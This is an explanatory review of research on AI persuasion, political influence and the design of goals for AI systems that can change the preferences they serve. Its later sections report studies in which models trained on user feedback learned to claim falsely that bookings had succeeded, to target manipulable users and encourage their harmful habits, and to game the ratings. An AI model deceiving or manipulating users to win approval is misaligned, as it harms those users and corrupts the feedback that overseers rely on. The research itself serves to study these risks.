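Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

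A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points compared with the control group. An earlier version raised it by 8.6 points, so the later stages of training seem to matter a lot. Model size and personalization mattered less. Training a model with ten times as much computing power would add an estimated 1.6 points, and tailoring the arguments to each person added about 0.4.

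The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models instructed to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Across versions of the experiment, models that made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive.

Many of the AI systems' factual claims were false, so people who changed their minds after hearing them had not necessarily learned something. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. This kind of persuasion would often fail Kanwal and Tran's condition that factual errors should not grow. But the falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since when the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

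Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders without telling participants which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

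The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. So AI's advantage appears to come from how much it can say, and a human campaigner with an equally good case could still lose to it in a text conversation.

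Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues on whether chatbots can change voting intentions. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 citizens said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, and then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became slightly more supportive, and the effect was larger among people who opposed that candidate. The researchers found similar effects before elections in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ in a real campaign.

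### How long the changes last

Several of these researchers later asked the same people again.

| What people discussed | Effect at first | Effect later | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK political issues, with GPT-4o | – | 36–42% of the first effect | 1 month |
| UK policy issues, with various AI models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 5–10 months |
| UK policy issues, with human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not clearly different from zero | 5–10 months |
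| Whether social media is good or bad, with a chatbot that favored it | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 standard deviations | 3 weeks |

A standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ from one another. If answers follow a bell curve, an upward shift of 0.17 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to a position higher than about 57 percent of it.

The effects don't seem to fade at a constant rate. If 60 percent of an effect disappeared every month, a shift of 12.9 points would be about 0.1 points after five months and almost zero after ten. The researchers instead found 1.9 points. Most of the change may therefore fade quickly while a small part lasts. However, this comparison combines different studies and models, and the 1.9 is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3).

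These follow-ups show how much of a one-time change in opinion lasts after people return to their normal lives, which is part of what a feedback measure needs. They don't show what happens if the same AI system keeps arguing for its position.

### Getting people to act

Political outcomes also depend on who acts on their preferences. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments included 14,779 UK adults. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

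The conversations that changed attitudes most did not produce the most petition signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05) across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Giving people information about the issue worked well for changing attitudes but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did.

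An AI system could affect policy without changing what anyone wants. Suppose 1,000 residents of a town favor a new park and 1,000 oppose it, and a tenth of each group would normally sign a petition for their side. If an AI assistant encourages only the supporters to sign, and a quarter of them do, the council receives 250 signatures for the park and 100 against. A researcher looking for preference drift would find none, but the assistant would have made one side look much larger than the other.

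AI can also be better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate. In the experiments that compared AI with skilled people, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. When participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Signing a petition takes little effort and a pound is little money, so the results may not carry over to actions that require more of either.

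### Persuasion in ordinary use

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot platform, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for four weeks before the experiment began.

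For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used the same chatbot without these instructions, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

| | Hidden persuasion for eight weeks | One open conversation |
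|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income | 54 per conversation that raised it | 212 |

A single open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations during those eight weeks, and 40 percent of participants never encountered the topic. The researchers had already tried to create more openings by adding an economics story to the platform's daily news and suggesting economic topics to discuss.

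Rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people who heard the argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a discussion of the policy itself.

Participants whose chatbot had the hidden instructions were also slightly more likely to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users might therefore lose customers, at least if they could switch to another chatbot.

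The experiment may overstate the effect of a real campaign, because few Americans have firm views on basic income and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. It may also understate the effect, because the model's instructions were deliberately restrained and participants knew they were in a study. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of only giving it instructions.

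Velez and colleagues also cite figures from the AI company Anthropic on how often people discuss politics with its assistant, Claude. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. With millions of users, even these small shares can amount to many conversations.

### Social media feeds

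Unlike a chatbot, which usually waits for someone to raise a topic, a feed can show political posts to people who never asked for them. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the switch changed the political content users saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

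Their own experiment on X suggests why that result might be misleading. The Meta researchers tested only what happens when an algorithm is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues also switched it on for people who had been using a chronological feed. The experiment took place in 2023, lasted seven weeks and included 4,965 active US users. Switching the algorithm on had these effects:

- Users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime.
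- They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Switching the algorithm on moved a combined index of all the questions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions. Switching it off moved the index by less than 0.02, which could easily be chance. So opinions did not return within seven weeks, and the accounts users had started following help explain why. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

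Only about 1,200 participants started with a chronological feed, so the estimates for switching the algorithm on are less precise than those for switching it off. The direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023. A different owner or algorithm could shift opinion the other way or not at all.

Neither switch affected affective polarization (hostility toward the opposing party) or which party people identified with. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to change people's X feeds for a week, moving up or down the posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. Gauthier and colleagues report that this did influence affective polarization. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so some of its effects on hostility may offset others.

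People's behavior may also respond to a feed sooner than their attitudes do. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had people use X's algorithmic and chronological feeds for a week each. They found a gap between behavior and perceptions, and concluded that attitudes were more resistant than behavior to the change of feed.

Effects on a whole debate may not show up when people are measured individually. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed consistently makes the debate on a platform less segregated. An experiment that measures each person's hostility separately would not detect this.

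Taking people off a platform altogether has sometimes had political effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result fell short of the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance. People who leave Facebook lose contact with friends, news and advertising there as well as the algorithm, so these experiments can't show how much of the effect comes from AI.

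### Everyday conversations with an assistant

An assistant can also influence people when nobody has told it to persuade them. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

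Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could wrongly convince them that the land is scrub. It could pressure them into thinking that jobs should always come before nature. Or it could draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think, which would leave their preferences unchanged but misinform the government about them.

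A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They used AI models to rate each conversation on three scales, each with the levels none, mild, moderate and severe.

| Type of potential | What it means | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant may give the user false beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
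| Value judgment distortion | The user leaves moral judgments to the assistant | The user says they trust only its ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user leaves decisions that involve their values to the assistant | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software.

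The assistant rarely invented a false belief. More often, it agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, and the user then built on its answer. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, the AI argued for its own position. An assistant that agrees with everyone could make people more certain of their views without changing the average opinion.

In about 0.018 percent of conversations, the researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant wrote, then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear cases of users adopting value judgments that weren't their own. But they could detect such a case only if the user noticed it and said so in the same conversation, which people whose values had really changed would be unlikely to do.

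The researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. A shift toward personal topics can't fully explain this, because the rate also rose within the topics that were already most affected. But people who rate conversations are not typical users, and the mix of people rating them may have changed over the period. Users may also have become more comfortable telling an assistant about their problems.

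Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general, so approval ratings would be a poor way to find the problem. The study shows how often people give an assistant the opportunity to change what they want. It can't show how much Claude changed what they want, because it has no comparison group and doesn't follow anyone across conversations.

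### Beliefs, attitudes and values

People can change their minds about a fact or a law without changing what matters to them. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: momentary wants, practical goals, identity and values. The experiments mostly measured opinions about particular facts, issues and candidates, which tend to be easier to change than identity or values.

| What researchers measured | Main finding |
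|---|---|
| Belief | Conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average in nine trials |
| Attitude to an issue | One persuasive conversation moved it by roughly 10 points out of 100, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation |
| Vote intention | Chatbots moved people toward a candidate they had opposed |
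| Party identity | Switching X's algorithm on or off had no detectable effect |
| Taste | Recommenders changed the tastes of simulated users |
| Lasting values | None of these experiments tested them |

Velez and colleagues cite the figure for conspiracy theories from a review of trials. Other researchers have used AI to convince people that conspiracy theories are true, so AI can also change accurate beliefs.

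The evidence on party identity could mean that AI has little influence on people's deeper commitments, or that the experiments were too short. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers on the X experiment works, favors the second explanation, noting that political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

### Whether small effects add up

The total effect of repeated persuasion depends on how it fades between attempts. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, and each moves their support for a policy by 10 points. The table shows the total shift right after each conversation under two invented assumptions. In the first, 60 percent of the accumulated shift fades every month. In the second, 14 percent of each new shift lasts forever and the rest fades before the next conversation.

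| Number of monthly conversations | 60 percent of the total fades each month | 14 percent of each shift is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 11.4 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 25.4 |
| 36 | 16.7 | 59 |

After two months, the shift is larger under the first assumption, but after three years it is more than three times as large under the second. A short experiment could therefore give the wrong impression of which kind of persuasion matters more. The figures in both columns depend on the thirty-sixth conversation working as well as the first, which is unlikely if the person has already heard the arguments.

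The best evidence on repetition comes from Velez and colleagues, who found no clear sign that the effect grew over the eight weeks. Participants whose usual conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but they did not change their minds more. This is evidence against the effect simply adding up with each conversation, although even the first group averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations each. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how the effect faded over five to ten months, but they leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound it.

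On X, the effect could last through the accounts people follow. A chatbot's effect could last in a similar way if the chatbot introduced people to a newspaper or an organization that they stayed with.

Opposite effects on different people can also cancel out, as the effects of party cues do when parties disagree. The chatbot in the hidden persuasion experiment argued against each participant's view, so it pushed supporters of basic income in one direction and opponents in the other. A company that wanted the policy would push everyone toward it.

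None of the conversation experiments described here gave people a second chatbot that argued for the other side. Participants could still read the news and talk to friends, and those in the election studies were living through real campaigns. The feed experiment on X was closer to normal competition because users still saw both liberal and conservative posts. A direct test would give some people one persuasive assistant and others two that disagree, then compare how far average opinion moves in each group.

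Even a small effect could decide a close vote. In an election with ten million voters, a one-point shift from one candidate to the other changes the margin by 200,000 votes. Hidden persuasion on basic income produced a shift of about one point, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

### From months to decades

The evidence is strongest for periods of weeks and months. In that time, AI can change people's attitudes to particular issues, mostly when they agree to a long conversation, and a small part of the change can remain after five to ten months. These results can't simply be extended to decades, because the total change depends on how fast each shift fades. A one-point shift repeated every eight weeks would add up to 65 points in ten years if it never faded, but would stay at one point if it faded as fast as the chatbot renewed it.

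Experiments on adults may also fail to detect some long-term changes. Kanwal and Tran describe research by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people's core values depend on the conditions they experience early in life, so a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. If this is right, AI could have almost no effect on the values of today's adults and a large effect on those of children who grow up with it. Researchers would see the full effect only when those children had become a large part of the public.

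The systems will also have changed by then. In the longest follow-up, people talked to models from 2024 to 2026. A child who starts using an assistant today will probably have used many others by the time they can vote.

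## What happens when a measure becomes an AI system's goal

Reporting a measure of people's influence doesn't change what they want. But if a company trains an AI system to score well on that measure, the system may be able to raise its score by changing people's preferences. Suppose the company rewarded the AI system in the worked example for closing the gap between what the public wants and what it gets. The system could deliver more of the policy or persuade the public to want less of it, and would get the same reward for either.

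In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues study how to choose a goal for an AI system that can change the preferences it serves. They compare eight possible goals and conclude that each one either encourages unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious.

### A model of changing evaluations

AI researchers often model a system's task as a series of steps. At each step, the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R scores each step. The system looks for the behavior with the highest total score over a set number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function usually stays the same throughout.

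Carroll and colleagues let the person's evaluation change by adding a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers any preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how the person evaluates the system's actions. The score becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person can give an action a high score in one cognitive state and a low score in another. The probability of each new pair (s′, θ′) depends on s, θ and a, so the action affects both the world and the person's next evaluation. In the worked example, the outcome y corresponds to s and the preference p to θ.

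The model doesn't specify which θ to use when scoring a step. Someone has to decide whether the person's past, present or future evaluation counts, and this choice determines the system's incentives.

### Bob's satisfaction at each moment

In the earlier example, an AI system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he returned to his natural state whenever it stopped. Carroll and colleagues give each step these scores:

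| | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward and argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement come close to maximizing it. Bob starts in his natural state, so the first act of influence scores −100 and each later one scores 100.

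| Horizon | Total if the system never influences Bob | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

When the horizon is longer than two steps, the system does best by influencing Bob from the start. Natural Bob would object to this influence even for the times when he would enjoy it.

If natural Bob could change his score from −100 to −10,000 to reflect how much he hates the idea, influenced Bob could raise his own scores to get his way, and neither would have a reason to stop. The totals also assume that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob.

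That assumption can produce influence that nobody wants. In another of their examples, a person's original self gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the influenced self gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Both selves would rather be left alone. Leaving the original self alone for three steps scores 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influenced self gives both options higher scores.

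### Initial preferences

A system that judges every step by Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts in his natural state, but keeps showing him conspiracy theories if he starts as a conspiracy theorist. If he then lost interest by chance, it would try to revive his interest, whatever he now wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob about his preferences again from time to time might not help, because once locked in, he would say he wants to stay as he is.

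A system can also lock in preferences by preventing people from discovering new ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps someone play a cooking video game. At first the player likes only delivering finished dishes, but players come to enjoy whatever task they do. If the player is about to carry an onion to a pot, a robot that serves this initial preference has a reason to block the way, because the player might start to prefer that task.

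This goal corresponds to the version of the fixed-preference measure that evaluates everything by initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues show that it can still give an AI system a reason to change people, even though their later preferences don't count. Their example is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he was a poet, he would dislike the life and score it −10 at every step.

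If we judge outcomes by Derek's initial ambition, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one. But becoming a poet makes him want not to be one, and the assistant then ignores this new preference.

### Natural and final preferences

A system could instead judge each step by what the person would have wanted at that time without the system, as a baseline measure does. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 study of recommenders did this, using randomly selected content as the baseline. This goal permits ordinary changes of mind, so the system wouldn't hold Bob to a view he would have dropped anyway. But the assistant would still wrongly push Derek into poetry. Without the assistant he would never become a poet, so he would never learn that he dislikes it, and his untested ambition would remain the standard.

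The goal also does not count improvements that only the system could bring about, such as a love of chemistry that a pupil develops because of an AI tutor.

A stricter version maximizes real-time satisfaction but forbids the system from moving preferences off their natural path at all. This removes the influence, but it would leave the system unable to do anything in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples. Kanwal and Tran's bounded influence condition is a similar but looser rule.

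Judging by final preferences has the opposite problem, because it doesn't limit how the system can change people. Even when the system plans only one step ahead, showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores 100 points according to the person he becomes, while leaving him alone scores 10. The measure does permit learning, so a city could introduce a congestion charge that residents oppose at first and later support. Like a feedback measure, it accepts whatever preferences people end up with, but it scores how well those preferences are satisfied rather than the effect of an earlier change.

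For Derek, the best plan is to keep him writing until the last step and then have him stop. He goes back to being an ambitious man who isn't a poet, and that version of him approves of the years he disliked at the time.

### A veto for every possible self

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule of their own. The system may follow a plan only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. If EU_θ is the total score a self θ expects from a plan, the condition is

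EU_θ(plan) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ the system could bring about

Among the plans that pass, the system picks one only if no other is better for some selves and worse for none. It never has to compare one self's points with another's.

The rule permits some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's future selves in the two careers would disagree about which is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either career. It is similar to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, which is whether people would approve of the nudge both before and after it.

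Of the four measures, an attainability measure is the closest to this rule, because it also considers what people might come to want. But that measure counts the goals people could reach, whereas this rule lets each possible self block a plan. One fanatical self that the system could create is enough to rule out a plan everyone else would welcome. A more persuasive system would also face more vetoes, because it could create more kinds of selves.

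### Eight goals compared

The table shows what a system with each goal would do. Bob starts in his natural state and the horizon is long unless otherwise stated.

| Goal | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Influences him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
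| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with preferences kept on their natural path | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged | One evaluation that the designer considers correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
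| Every self | All the selves the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Only three goals lead the AI system to leave both men alone. One is the privileged goal, which relies on the designer to know the answer. The other two would also rule out Bob's piano lessons, which have the same mathematical structure as the conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between caution, which favors doing nothing, and a moral judgment about which influence is acceptable. They doubt that a definitive standard exists, but point out that people often help one another in acceptable ways without one.

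Eight failures don't prove that every goal fails, and simple examples can't show how often the failures would occur in practice. The piano example applies more broadly, because it counts against any formula that ignores what the influence is about. More data wouldn't solve the problem either, since Carroll and colleagues already assume the designer knows every evaluation a person could have and how each action would change it. A real designer would have to estimate all of this.

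### Why the horizon matters

Bob's system starts to influence him only when it looks at least three steps ahead, so making AI systems shortsighted might seem to solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that explains the appeal of this idea. It applies to cases with a finite number of states, no randomness, and two possible evaluations, where the system can switch a person from the first to the second but not back. If the person's average real-time satisfaction after the switch can be higher than the best average possible without it, then with a long enough horizon, every optimal plan includes the switch.

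This happens because the loss from changing someone is limited, while the gain keeps growing. Suppose that a system loses 1,000 points once for changing a person and then gains one extra point per step. A system that plans for 500 steps after the change won't make it, but one that plans for 2,000 steps will. The person's original objection only increases the number of steps before the gain exceeds the loss.

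A short horizon makes this kind of influence less worthwhile and rules out influence that takes many steps. But it also makes the system ignore long-term harm. Suppose a news story is worth 5 points to a reader and clickbait is worth 8, but after seeing clickbait the reader stops trusting the site and gives everything 1 point. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 points, while showing only news earns 15. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans further ahead might also learn how to make people addicted.

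No simple rule relates the horizon to the amount of influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influence is impossible with a horizon of 1 step, possible but not worthwhile with 2 to 5, worthwhile with 6 to 15, and no longer worthwhile from 16 onward.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. Suppose a recommender always picks the video that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. It makes one choice at a time, but the length of a session depends on everything the user watches afterward. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining such a system on the results of the system's own choices, and the predictions become accurate enough, the system will eventually choose videos as if it had planned the whole session.

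Companies also often train chatbots on ratings of single responses or conversations. *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, argues that these ratings put too much weight on how supportive a response feels at the time, even when it leaves the user worse off later. *Who's in Charge?* provides some evidence that training may not correct this. It tested a preference model, which scores possible responses during training. Anthropic had designed this model to favor helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but it sometimes gave higher scores to the responses with more potential to disempower users.

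### Experiments on training with user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what language models learn when simulated users rate them in conversations of only one or two turns. In one setting, the model's attempts to book tickets failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when it told them so. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model being trained learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

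In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful habits such as drug use. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging these habits, it learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than it had before training.

These results show that a short horizon doesn't prevent manipulation, but they reveal less about long horizons. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, so a better method might reveal one. Most of the tactics exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see, so the experiment is better evidence that AI systems learn to game feedback than that they learn to change preferences.

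Simulated users may also be too easy to manipulate. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic and more alike than real ones. But training on real users' feedback raises similar concerns. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), models trained to win real users' approval got significantly more positive feedback in live tests, but they also showed undesirable changes in behavior and new ways of gaming the ratings.

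More recent work suggests that AI systems can favor old preferences without being told to. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation in which a life event changes what the user wants. All of them picked the outdated preference more often than random errors would explain. Giving the models better access to past conversations didn't solve this, because users mentioned the event but never stated the new preference. An assistant that keeps acting on what someone used to want could have some of the same effects as lock-in, even if it has no goal of preserving those preferences.

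*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) tests whether language models make views converge across a whole population by learning people's beliefs, repeating them back and then learning from the result. In records of real chatbot use, the range of concepts in people's messages fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage different uses, so the drop doesn't show that anyone's beliefs changed.

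### Measures that people only report

A researcher who only reports a measure still has to decide which preferences count, and that choice leads to the same misjudgments as when the measure is a goal. Derek's unhappy life as a poet counts as a success if the measure uses his initial ambition, and so does Bob's conversion if it uses his final preferences. But reporting the measure gives no one a reason to convert Bob unless someone gains from a better score.

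A report can also give more than one answer, whereas an AI system's goal must rank the possible plans so that the system can act. If the system influences Bob for ten steps, the total is −1,000 by his initial preferences, 800 by his satisfaction at each moment and 1,000 by his final preferences. A researcher can publish all three figures, and the differences between them are a warning that the system changed his preferences. The every-self rule is also more useful in a report than as a goal, because a report can list the possible selves who would object to a plan without ruling the plan out.

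The difference between reporting a measure and training on it shrinks once people act on the report. Suppose a company builds twenty versions of an assistant and releases the one with the best published score. The company has optimized for the measure, even if it didn't train any version on it. A government that awards contracts by score also optimizes for the measure. Anyone who publishes a measure should therefore consider how a system could score well without having the quality the measure is meant to track.

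Under a fixed-preference measure, a system neither gains nor loses by changing people's actual preferences. A feedback measure could reward a system for stopping people from ever changing their minds. In the worked example, this would raise the feedback reading at period ten from 0.054 to 0.5, and people would seem to have gained influence by losing the ability to learn.

A baseline measure removes the direct reward for changing preferences, but it gives a company a reason to choose a comparison group that makes it look good. An attainability measure can reward useful deception, as when an AI system gets neighbors to clear the snow by lying to them.

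A company could protect one measure by using it only as a check and keeping it out of training and decisions about which version to release. An average might still hide the problem. If a system took away all the influence of the 2 percent of users who are easiest to manipulate and left everyone else's intact, average influence would fall by only 2 percent. The company would have to check small groups of users separately, including those the system treats differently.
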